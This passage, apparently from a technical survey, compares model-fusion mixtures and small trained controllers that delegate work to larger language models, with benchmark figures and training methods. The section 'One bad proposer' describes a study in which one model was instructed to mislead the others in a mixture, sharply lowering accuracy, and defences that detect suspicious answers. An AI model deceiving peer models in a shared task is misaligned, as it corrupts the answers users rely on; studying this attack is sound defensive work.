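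Another test with small open models was less favourable to merging. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026), a fusion of three models using 30 calls scored 63.8% on the paper's top-choice measure, while one call to Gemma 4 E4B with randomness turned off scored 69.2%.

### One bad proposer

A misleading answer can do far more damage than a weak one. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) built mixtures of seven models in three layers and instructed one model to mislead the others. The score on AlpacaEval fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using a mixture.

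Another test used questions about long stories. The aggregator couldn't see the story, and each of the other models saw only part of it. The mixture answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. When one model in the second layer argued against the right answer, accuracy fell to 44.3%, not much above the 37.9% that the aggregator scored alone. This is close to a worst case because the aggregator couldn't check what the other models told it. The honest models also knew the correct answers, which inflates the 92.8% score.

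Larger aggregators resisted dishonest answers better, although those with 70 and 405 billion weights did about equally well and both still lost accuracy. Defences that looked for suspicious answers without knowing which model was dishonest recovered most of the loss. People who combine open models may download some from publishers they know little about, so this risk is more practical for them than for a company that runs its own models.

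Mediocre models usually do less harm. In an earlier round of OpenRouter's tests, Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, found that adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall score (65.9% instead of 66.0%). The larger panel gained 2.4 points on academic questions and lost 2.7 on general knowledge. Letting models debate doesn't reliably filter out errors. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best same-model team in six of eight cases.

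### What merging costs

In 2024, merging could be good value because open models were much cheaper than closed ones. Wang and colleagues found that a two-layer mixture cost about as much as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval. Some newer designs make many more calls. In the method of Wen and colleagues, each of five models answers, comments on all five answers and revises its own, and another call merges the results. If every comment is a separate call, one layer takes 5 + 25 + 5 + 1 = 36 calls. Stopping early when the answer has settled saves about 11% of the tokens.

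Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company, tried the mixture feature of the Hermes Agent software and reported that it cost about 80 times as much as Opus alone, which is an extreme case. According to Thomas, a Fusion panel of cheaper models cost half as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored almost as well on DRACO, though a fused answer often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

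Running several models costs more than running one, so operators have reason to merge answers only for hard requests. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes open-source software with a router that sends simple requests to a single fast model and difficult ones to a panel of models. The whole panel can run on the operator's own machines, so a system of open models can use this method without a company's service.

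### Open mixtures against closed models of their own date

Mixtures of only open models have beaten closed frontier models on tests graded by another model. The 2024 system beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, it scored 9.25, compared with 9.19 for GPT-4o and 9.31 for GPT-4 Turbo. In January 2026, Wen and colleagues' mixture of five open models with 12 to 32 billion active weights scored 77.4% on AlpacaEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 69.8%, but the comparison left out GPT-5, which was already available.

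OpenRouter's panel of cheaper models comes close to a frontier model on research tasks. It scored 64.7% on DRACO, against 65.3% for Fable 5, which completed only 93 of the 100 tasks. Two of the panel's three proposers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are open. The third, Gemini 3 Flash, is closed, as is Opus 4.8, which wrote the final answer, so the result doesn't show how well an all-open panel would do. Merging two answers from Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher, at 65.5%.

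The panel's advantage over its members is also uncertain. In the May tests, the best of the three scored 42.0% alone and the panel scored 63.8%, a gain of almost 22 points. In the June tests, DeepSeek alone scored 60.3%, up from 40.6%, and the gain shrank to 4.4 points. The two rounds used different models to write the final answer, but most of the change came from the single models' scores. vLLM treats OpenRouter's figures as encouraging and plans larger tests of its own.

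None of these mixtures has matched the best closed model available at the time on a broad set of tasks with checkable answers. The Avengers came closest, beating GPT-4.1, but it never merged answers from different models. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that in mathematics the best open model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, was 20% behind GPT-5.5 overall, and further behind on tasks that require more than a final answer, such as writing proofs. The four points that merging added on MATH in 2024 would not close a gap of that size.

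## Training a small model to plan and delegate

A planning controller divides the work between models, whereas a mixture puts the same question to all of them. The simplest way to build a controller is to describe the available models to an ordinary language model and ask it to delegate, but this works badly. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) tested this approach on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sent the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. When GPT-5 was the controller, it chose itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases.

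In late 2025, researchers at NVIDIA and the Japanese company Sakana AI trained small models to plan and delegate. These controllers beat the best single model in their pools, mostly by a few points when that model could reason at full length. In all three main experiments, the strongest workers were closed models.

### ToolOrchestra's loop

Su and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, started from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and called the trained version Orchestrator. Everything it can call counts as a tool, including web search, a program that runs Python code, functions such as checking a flight's status, and other language models. It works in a loop:

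1. Orchestrator reads the task and the record so far, and reasons in text about what to do next.
2. It writes a call that names one tool and gives the input, such as a question for a maths model.
3. Software runs the call and adds the tool's response to the record.

The loop ends when the task is finished or after 50 turns. Orchestrator receives each response before writing its next call, so it can try a second model when the first one's answer looks wrong.

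The small model learns what each model is good at from a written description. To produce each description, the researchers ran that model on ten random training tasks and had another model summarise how it did. The description of Qwen3-32B says it is strong in maths and biology but gets exact chemical names wrong.

### Rewards for being right, cheap and fast

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt at a task. ToolOrchestra gives a wrong attempt zero. A right one scores

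*R* = *αo* + *βc* + *γs* + Σ *pᵢmᵢ*

Here *o* stands for the correct outcome, *c* for cheapness, *s* for speed and *mᵢ* for how often the attempt used tool *i*. The software rescales each so that the lowest value among the attempts at a task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights *α*, *β*, *γ* and *pᵢ* lie between 0 and 1 and reflect the user's preferences.

The last term accounts for the user's preferences between tools. In one example, a company employee has confidential files and plenty of computing power, and wants to avoid outside services. The preference weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else, including accuracy. Accuracy still matters because a wrong attempt earns nothing.

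Suppose a user cares about accuracy (*α* = 1) and half as much about cost (*β* = 0.5), and Orchestrator makes four attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Cheapness *c* | Reward *R* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 cents | 0.75 | 1.375 | +1.28 |
| B | Right | 10 cents | 0 | 1 | +0.67 |
| C | Wrong | 2 cents | 1 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D | Wrong | 6 cents | 0.5 | 0 | −0.98 |

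The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then adjusts Orchestrator's weights to make the text it wrote in A and B more likely and the text in C and D less likely, with the largest adjustment for A. A cap on how far the probabilities can move in one update keeps training stable. This algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and ToolOrchestra's version used eight attempts per task.

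If every attempt is right, the outcome term doesn't vary and the software sets it to zero, so Orchestrator only learns from easy tasks to be cheaper, be faster or follow the user's preferences more closely. The researchers also discard attempts with badly formatted calls and groups of attempts with nearly identical rewards, because such groups carry little information.

### Training tasks and randomised tools

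Tasks that require several tool calls and have a checkable answer are scarce, so Su and colleagues had language models generate them. For each of ten fields, such as medicine, railways and finance, a model wrote a database, functions for reading and changing it, and tasks, each with its correct sequence of function calls. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, changes the right entries and tells the user what the task requires. The researchers removed tasks that models could not solve in eight tries or that needed no action.

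This produced 4,063 tasks. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports training Orchestrator on 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts, which is very little data for a language model.

Each training example offered a random subset of the tools, and prices also varied. If GPT-5 were always available at the same price, the controller could learn to call it every time. Because the tools change, the controller has to read the list and choose from the tools available.

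### What Orchestrator gained from its workers

Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-Bench. Each FRAMES question needs facts from two to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model serves customers by calling functions. "Basic tools" in the table means search, code and these functions, but no other models to call. Cost is the average per question on HLE and FRAMES.

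| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator, basic tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

Orchestrator beat GPT-5 by 2 to 2.5 points on each test at less than a third of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench is uncertain because OpenAI reports a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

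Most of Orchestrator's score comes from the models it calls. Access to them raised the untrained Qwen3-8B from 4.7 to 30.6 on HLE, and training added another 6.5 points. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds, mainly because Orchestrator called GPT-5 less often. On τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps.

Averaged over the three tests, Orchestrator made 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini, 1.3 to the open general model Qwen3-32B, and only 0.3 to the open specialist models for coding and maths combined. Two thirds of its calls to other models therefore went to closed ones.

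The researchers also gave Orchestrator a pool of models it had not seen in training. The pool included Claude Opus 4.1, other closed models and several open ones, but not GPT-5. Orchestrator scored 22.0 on HLE, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. It beat every untrained controller with the same pool, as well as Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools, which scored 19.8, 63.5 and 46.0. But it could not make up for losing GPT-5, and scored 15 points lower on HLE and 31 lower on τ²-Bench than with the original pool.

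### Trinity's roles

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a much smaller controller. It is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, and it writes no instructions at all. The software feeds it the conversation so far, discards whatever text it produces and keeps its internal representation of the second-to-last token, a list of 1,024 numbers called *h*. A small added layer, the head, turns that list into ten scores:

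*z* = *Wh*

*W* is a table of 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 trainable weights. Seven of the scores rank the seven models in the pool, and the other three rank the roles that the chosen model could play:

- A thinker plans, breaks the problem down or criticises the work so far.
- A worker carries out a concrete step, such as a calculation or a piece of code.
- A verifier checks the current solution and either accepts it or asks for a revision.

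The chosen model receives a prompt for its role, the question, and the full record of earlier turns. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. On a depreciation problem, for example, Trinity called a thinker to split up the task, then a worker to do the arithmetic, and then a verifier, which confirmed the result and noted edge cases.

The roles let a tiny controller work without being able to plan, because a thinker from the pool does the planning. The head mainly needs to recognise the type of problem and the stage the work has reached. Recognising the type is easy. A simple classifier could tell from *h* which of the four training benchmarks a question came from with 100% accuracy, much as the routers in earlier experiments recognised types of question.

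### Evolution instead of gradients

Trinity learns only whether the final answer was right, after up to five calls to large models. No single weight in the head has much effect on that. Standard reinforcement learning estimates each weight's effect separately, and here the estimates were mostly noise. Xu and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES:

1. Start from one setting of the trainable weights.
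2. Make 32 variants by changing the weights at random.
3. Run each variant 16 times and record how often it succeeds.
4. Average the best variants, counting better ones more heavily, and start again from the result.

The search tunes the head and 9,216 scaling factors inside the small model. It also learns how much to vary each weight. Each round takes 512 complete runs. Leaving out the scaling factors lowered Trinity's average score from 70.4 to 67.9.

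The researchers trained the same controller in other ways for comparison. Random search tried many settings and kept the best. Supervised training taught the head to imitate the best choice of model for each question, without any later turns. The tests were LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems), MATH500 (competition maths), and MMLU and RLPR (both general reasoning).

| Training method | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
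|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 26.6 |
| Random search | 37.4 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 34.5 |
| Supervised training | 59.2 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 36.0 |
| Evolutionary search | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.1 |

Supervised training came closest, but it requires the right choice to be known in advance. Finding that choice for a single turn took 147,000 queries, and trying every combination of models and roles over five turns would take about 86 billion.

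### Trinity against its best worker

Xu and colleagues first limited every model to 4,096 tokens per answer and its minimum amount of reasoning. Under these limits, Trinity averaged 70.4 on the four tests. Its average fell to 67.0 when they removed the roles and to 66.0 when they kept the roles but used GPT-5 for every turn, so choosing roles and choosing models each helped.

They then lifted the limit on turns for LiveCodeBench, without retraining. Trinity scored 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test had 175 problems, so the lead over GPT-5 is about four problems. The lead also depends on the extra turns, since Trinity scored only 82.3% with a limit of two. The pool contained four open models and three closed ones, but training had narrowed Trinity's choices on this test to the closed models.

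Trinity also transferred to four kinds of test it had not trained on, again with the token limit in place:

| Test | Best single model | Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 9.37 | 9.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 76.8 |

Trinity matched or beat the best single model on each test, and no single model was best on all of them. Its margins were small, though. On AIME, which has 30 questions, it led by one question.

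### The Conductor's written workflows

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, gave their controller much more freedom. The Conductor has 7 billion weights and writes a plan of up to five steps before any worker model starts. The plan consists of three lists with one entry per step: the models, their instructions, and the earlier results each model can see. The last worker's answer goes to the user.

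One test question asks how much more Pam pays than Susan for show tickets that cost $20 each. Susan buys four at 25% off and Pam buys five at 30% off. The Conductor's plan, slightly shortened, was:

| Step | Model | Instruction | Earlier results visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Calculate the cost of four tickets at 25% off | None |
| 2 | Model 2 | Calculate the cost of five tickets at 30% off | None |
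| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference between the two costs | All |

The first step gives $60 and the second $70, so the third gives $10. The first two steps are independent, so neither model needs the other's work. For a programming problem, the Conductor instead wrote a chain in which one model devised an algorithm and a second, which could see the algorithm, turned it into code.

Access lists also let a plan keep attempts independent. If two models answer the same question without seeing each other's work, a mistake by one doesn't mislead the other, and a third model can compare the answers. A model that sees an earlier answer can correct it but may also copy its errors.

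In the main version, each step sees either everything before it or nothing. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that could choose which earlier steps each step sees. It learned to use this control but averaged 71.4 on the four tests that Trinity also used, compared with 72.4 for the main version. Hiding only some of the results probably helps little because plans have at most five steps.

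The instructions matter more. When the researchers gave every worker the same request to solve the question, the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3 to 58.6, while scores on the other three tests fell by less than a point each. A smaller Conductor with 3 billion weights settled on the same workers as the larger one but wrote worse instructions. In one case it told the first model to leave out its reasoning, so the model checking the answer had less to check.

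### Training the Conductor

The Conductor also learned through GRPO, with a simpler reward than ToolOrchestra's. A plan that the software cannot parse scores 0, a parseable plan that leads to a wrong answer scores 0.5, and one that leads to a right answer scores 1. The reward does not include cost, yet the trained Conductor used an average of three steps out of a possible five.

The training set had only 960 problems. In each of 200 updates, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, so the workers carried out about 51,000 plans in all. The Conductor itself trained on two graphics processors. Reinforcement learning worked here, probably because the Conductor writes its decisions as text and training could adjust its whole language model. The same method had failed for Trinity, which has under 20,000 trainable weights and a single right-or-wrong signal.

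Four example plans in the prompt also helped. Without them, the average dropped to 67.8. Examples from unrelated tasks worked better than examples from the training tasks, perhaps because the Conductor could not simply copy them.

During training, the Conductor began to use planners and checkers without being shown a fixed pattern. On multiple-choice questions it usually used one or two steps. On hard programming problems it often had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than using GPT-5 as the planner. Sometimes it had Gemini direct the other models in its place.

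### The Conductor against its best worker

The pool had the same seven workers as Trinity's. With full reasoning budgets, the results were:

| Test | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 99.4 |
| MMLU | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 94.1 |
| RLPR | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37.9 |
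| GPQA Diamond | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |

The Conductor averaged 77.3 over the seven tests, and GPT-5 averaged 74.8. A router that always picked the best worker for each test would average 75.8, so choosing one worker per test can't account for about 1.5 points of the Conductor's lead over GPT-5. The Conductor beat the best worker on all seven tests, though several times by less than a point.

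The Conductor's lead was much larger when the researchers limited the workers to 4,096 tokens and minimal reasoning. On the first four tests in the table, the Conductor averaged 72.4 and the best worker, Gemini, averaged 64.1. On the other three, which the Conductor had not trained on, it averaged 61.9, against 52.3 for Gemini and 54.2 for Trinity. Working in several short steps partly makes up for the lost reasoning, so these results overstate how much delegation helps a model that can reason at length.

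To separate the effect of planning from the choice of workers, Nielsen and colleagues ran the Conductor with GPT-5 as its only worker. Averaged over AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 alone scored 68.6, the Conductor with only GPT-5 scored 69.8, and the Conductor with its full pool scored 72.9. Splitting the work among copies of GPT-5 added 1.2 points, and using different models added another 3.1, mostly on GPQA and BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 was not the best worker.

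The same workers scored lower when other methods combined them. A mixture-of-agents with a randomly chosen aggregator averaged 62.1, below Gemini alone, and cost twice as much as the Conductor. Wrong answers from the weaker open models sometimes misled the aggregator.

Training also gave the Conductor information about its pool that a much stronger model lacked. When GPT-5 wrote the plans for all seven workers, the average score over LiveCodeBench and the three tests above was 60.0, compared with 75.6 for the Conductor. GPT-5 used small open models in the wrong places. For example, it made one the final checker, and that model then broke the required format. Restricting GPT-5 to the three closed workers raised its average to 70.0.

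### Plans that change along the way

The Conductor writes its whole plan before it receives any results, so it can't change the plan if the first worker fails. Nielsen and colleagues added a second round, in which the Conductor receives the final answer and can accept it or write another plan. This raised the average on the three unfamiliar tests from 61.9 to 63.0. Most of the gain came from BigCodeBench, where the Conductor moved work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini after GPT-5 did poorly.

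Later systems plan in stages from the start. The controller in *E³-Orch* (2026) sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, runs the independent ones in parallel, and then sets another goal or finishes. The controller in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) first chooses between answering directly and delegating, so it handles simple questions without calling workers. It learns from a teacher's checked examples and then through reinforcement learning on the harder problems that remain.

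*AOrchestra* (2026) trains its controller to copy an expert's decisions. It also offers a method that works without changing the controller's weights. Another model uses past runs to edit the controller's instructions, with the aim of improving results and cutting costs. This method also suits closed models, which outsiders can't retrain.

### New workers

New open models appear constantly, so a useful controller has to be able to use them. The Conductor knows its workers only by number, because Nielsen and colleagues hid the names to keep it from relying on prior assumptions about them. If a new model took over an old one's number, the Conductor would therefore treat it like the old model. The researchers did fine-tune a version on random subsets of the pool, but *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that these subsets always came from the same fixed set of workers, so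 the test doesn't show whether the Conductor can use models it wasn't trained with. To include the Conductor in a comparison, the researchers behind that paper retrained it on their own six workers.

ToolOrchestra's written descriptions work better for this purpose because an operator can run a new model on ten tasks, generate a description and add the model to the list without retraining. The earlier test with unfamiliar models suggests that Orchestrator can use such descriptions. NVIDIA has released the training code, and anyone can download the controller's weights from its *Nemotron Orchestrator 8B* page. Sakana AI sells its approach as a service, which *Sakana Fugu* describes as built on Trinity and the Conductor.

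### Open workers only

Nielsen and colleagues tested a pool without closed models, which neither Su and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did. They used the Conductor that they had fine-tuned on random subsets. Its open workers were Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With only these workers, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

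This is the most direct evidence that a small trained controller can lift open models above a closed one, but the comparison was easy for the Conductor because every model was under the token limit and Claude's extended reasoning was switched off. Claude was also the weakest of the three closed workers under that limit. It averaged 61.0 on the four main tests, compared with 63.7 for GPT-5 and 64.1 for Gemini. The best open worker alone averaged 56.4, so the Conductor gained a good deal from combining open models.

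With full reasoning budgets, the open workers were much further behind. The best of them scored 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.9 for GPT-5, so a controller would need a very large gain to close the gap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the same limit in Puppeteer, an early system that trained a controller to choose which model works next. Its workers stayed fixed during training, so the existing pool limited its possible gains.

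*COLLATOR* (2026) uses only open workers. Its controller, which began as a general model with 7 billion weights, chooses among Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Because these workers differ in size rather than subject, the controller learns when to use a bigger model, not how to divide work among specialists.

The Conductor's open workers were also general models, which a strict tier would keep closed. Nielsen and colleagues suggest adding workers that are not language models, such as AlphaFold and models that control robots, which the Conductor would connect using plain language. They describe this as unexplored.

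## Whether the controller must itself be a general model

Small controllers can run assemblies of much larger models, and Trinity's has fewer than 20,000 trainable weights. This is weak evidence that a controller could be narrow enough to release under a strict tier, because the trained planning controllers all began as general language models and most of their workers were stronger general models. A capable worker can plan, check and write in the controller's place, but a pool of narrow models has no such worker, so the controller would have to do these things itself.

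### The controller's five jobs

A controller has to identify the type of request, split the work, instruct the worker models, judge their results and combine them into an answer. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to do all five, and the smaller of its two versions has 3 billion weights. Some of these tasks need only a much smaller model.

| Job | What it requires | Smallest system shown to do it |
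|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Which past requests this one resembles, and which worker did well on them | A lookup table and an embedding model with 22.7 million weights |
| Split | The steps that such a task needs, and their order | A language model with 3 billion weights |
| Brief | What each worker needs to know, in a form it accepts | Trinity's fixed prompts, or 3 billion weights to write new ones |
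| Judge | What a correct and complete result looks like | Automatic tests for code, otherwise 3 billion weights |
| Combine | How the partial results fit together | A majority vote on short answers, otherwise 3 billion weights |

Recognising the type of a request takes little subject knowledge, since a router can group algebra problems together without being able to solve them. But splitting a task requires some idea of how that kind of work normally goes. For the plan to run, every step must also name a real worker, and no two steps can wait for each other. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 95.4% of plans ran, but only 60.4% did when the controller was trained without the reward for well-formed plans. The controller's scores fell by about four to six points when it had to plan the whole task at the start instead of one intermediate goal at a time, so good splitting seems to depend on understanding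 the early results.

*AOrchestra* tested how much a brief should contain, using 50 questions from GAIA, a set of practical tasks that need web searches, files and several steps. Workers solved 86% when given only an instruction, 84% when also given the controller's whole history, and 96% when given the instruction and a selection from that history. The selection's lead is only five or six questions, but it makes sense that selection helps. In a specialised field, though, choosing the details that matter takes some knowledge of the field.

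Judging an answer is easiest when software can test it, as it can for code. A legal opinion can't be tested this way, so the judge has to know what a good one looks like. Trinity assigns the judging to a verifier from its pool, while the controller that Liu and colleagues trained decides after each stage whether the task is finished.

A controller can give poor answers even when its workers are excellent. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with 7 billion weights that could answer a question itself, adopt a worker's reply unchanged, or write its own answer after reading the replies. It rarely adopted a reply. On a test of following instructions, its three versions scored 78% to 81%, while GPT-5, one of the workers, scored 95% alone. The small controller probably lost points by writing its own answers when it should have passed on a worker's reply.

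### Selectors with very few trained weights

Xu and colleagues also tried shrinking Trinity's head, the layer that chooses a model and a role, to about 1,000 weights, a tenth of its usual size. Each of the ten scores then depends on its own block of about 100 numbers from the small model's representation. The smaller head averaged 63.5 on the four training tests, and the full head averaged about 70. Trinity scored 66.0 when it sent every turn to GPT-5, so the smaller head lost the benefit of choosing between models.

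Counting only the head leaves out the language model underneath, which has 0.6 billion pretrained weights and produces the head's input. Trinity's performance depends heavily on which representation the head receives. Its average fell from 70.4 to 64.7 when the head used the last token's representation instead of the second-to-last token's. The underlying model, Qwen3-0.6B, is weak, but it is still a general language model, so a strict tier would keep it closed.

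Trinity also relies on its workers to plan and check, and the thinker can specify which role should come next. The design shows that a tiny component can choose among general models. If the pool contained only a protein predictor, a speech transcriber and a weather model, none of them could act as thinker or verifier.

### Swapping one controller for another

The simplest way to measure a controller's contribution is to keep the workers and replace the controller. An early example is HuggingGPT, a 2023 system in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 planned each request, chose models from the Hugging Face website to carry out the steps, and wrote the reply. Many of these workers did one thing, such as captioning images, so the controller supplied nearly all the general ability. With the small open models Alpaca and Vicuna as controllers instead, the plans were much worse and far fewer requests succeeded.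 Small open models have improved greatly since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Su and colleagues gave seven controllers the same tools and workers, including GPT-5, and tested them on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Controller | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 21.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 49 billion | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 30.6 |
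| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Undisclosed | 34.6 |
| Orchestrator (Qwen3-8B after training) | 8 billion | 37.1 |

A controller's size was a poor guide to its performance, partly because the untrained Qwen3-8B favoured GPT-5 as a worker while GPT-5 favoured the weaker GPT-5-mini. Qian and colleagues similarly found that untrained Qwen controllers sent more than 75% of their calls to GPT-5, while GPT models usually answered the questions themselves. The ranking of controllers therefore partly reflects how readily each one passes questions to the strongest worker. GPT-5 working alone with web search and code scored 35.1, more than any of the untrained controllers. A pool of narrow models has no strong general worker to which a controller could send most questions.

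The controller's own ability matters more in *AOrchestra*, where the controller never works on the task and can only delegate or finish. With Gemini 3 Flash as the worker throughout, the results on GAIA's 165 questions were:

| Controller | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 3 Flash works alone) | 49.1 | 7 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.0 | 36 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned on 2,000 recorded runs | 68.5 | 68 cents |
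| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 79 cents |

Even the untrained small controller improved on the worker alone, but it scored 23 points lower than Gemini did with the same workers. Tuning it on recordings of Gemini acting as controller closed half that gap. Part of the improvement came from the tuned controller making 56% more attempts. Better set-ups can also help without a small controller. OpenHands, another program for running AI agents, scored 66.1 with Gemini 3 Flash.

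However, a stronger model is not always a better controller. The small trained Conductor did much better than a prompted GPT-5 with the same workers. Xu and colleagues report that Trinity beat the other methods they compared on its four main tests, including one that used a prompted language model as coordinator. General ability probably matters more on long tasks like GAIA's, where the controller has to work out what to do next.

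### What small controllers fail to learn

Qian and colleagues hoped that training would teach their controller to switch models after a disappointing result, use several in parallel, or have one model improve another's work. A wrong answer earned no reward, and a right one earned a fixed bonus minus the cost of the calls. Training raised the best-balanced version's score on a 2024 competition maths test from 19% to 74% and lowered its cost. But the controller settled into a simple routine of reading the question, picking a model and formatting the answer.

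The researchers blame reinforcement learning, which tends to stop exploring once a safe strategy works reasonably well. Their set-up probably contributed. They describe switching off parallel and chained calls, and they capped each conversation at three turns, to limit delay and cost. The Conductor, which is the same size but had more freedom, did learn to use planners and checkers.

They also found that a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights failed as a controller, while the 7-billion version succeeded. The newer Qwen3-4B was hard to train because it kept reasoning on its own instead of calling other models. Seven billion weights is not a hard minimum, however, because Liu and colleagues successfully trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 controller. It scored lower than the 7-billion version on every test, including 15.2 against 20.5 on GAIA.

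Qian and colleagues suggest showing a controller examples of complex plans before reinforcement learning begins. The results in *COLLATOR* support this. Its controller writes a plan that gives each worker a duty, a size (7, 14 or 32 billion weights) and a list of earlier results to read. A model with 32 billion weights wrote 500 example plans, and the controller learned from those first:

| Training of the controller | Score on MMLU |
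|---|---|
| None | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.5 |
| Example plans only | 72.9 |
| Example plans, then reinforcement learning | 83.1 |
| The same, with credit for single choices | 84.3 |

A single model answering directly scored 74.5, so using the untrained controller was far worse than using none. For the last row, the researchers changed one thing in a plan, such as replacing a specific duty with a generic one, and ran the plan again. They then used the difference in reward to train the controller on only the changed text. This also cut the workers' token use by 15.5%.

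In both COLLATOR and AOrchestra, the small controller learned to plan from a larger general model's examples. The controller doesn't need the larger model after training. If a rule closed all strong general models, people could still train new controllers on examples from older open models, or on examples already recorded from closed ones.

### Assemblies made only of open models

COLLATOR, which uses only open models, averaged 90.7 over six tests of general knowledge, maths and programming. The best competing multi-model system averaged 88.5, and a single model, using a vote over several sampled answers, averaged 86.8. Planning added about four points over repeated sampling. Most of the tests are fairly easy by current standards, including school maths and short programs, and the comparison includes no closed models.

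Writing specific duties made a small difference: with generic duties, the MMLU score fell from 84.3 to 82.4. It fell further, to 80.9, when workers could not see each other's results. Using the 14-billion-parameter model for every step lowered accuracy by less than two points on each of three tests but doubled token use on one of them, so choosing the worker's size mostly saved money.

Liu and colleagues used an even smaller pool. Their controller has 7 billion weights, and its two workers are copies of the same 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, one of which accepts a longer context. The workers can search the web, run Python and read files. The researchers later replaced the workers with GPT-5-mini, a closed model, without retraining the controller.

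| System | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 10.7 | 72.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 16.7 | 77.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Controller with Qwen workers | 35.0 | 90.4 | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 48.3 | 89.7 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Controller with GPT-5-mini workers | 73.2 | 98.0 | 45.7 | 26.2 |

The controller greatly improved the scores of its weak open workers, but a small closed model answering directly beat the combined open system on three of these four tests. Better workers raised the scores much further, and the controller was also effective with them.

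Liu and colleagues also replaced one Qwen worker with Qwen2.5-Math, a specialist of the same size, and gave the controller the two workers' rankings in maths and general ability. The score rose from 90.4 to 91.3 on MATH500 and from 35.0 to 35.2 on AIME. These gains were about the same as those on tests unrelated to maths. Adding a general model with 14 billion weights helped more, raising the AIME score to 37.2. The controller could use a specialist it had not been trained with, but the gain was small.

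### Openly developed "glue" models

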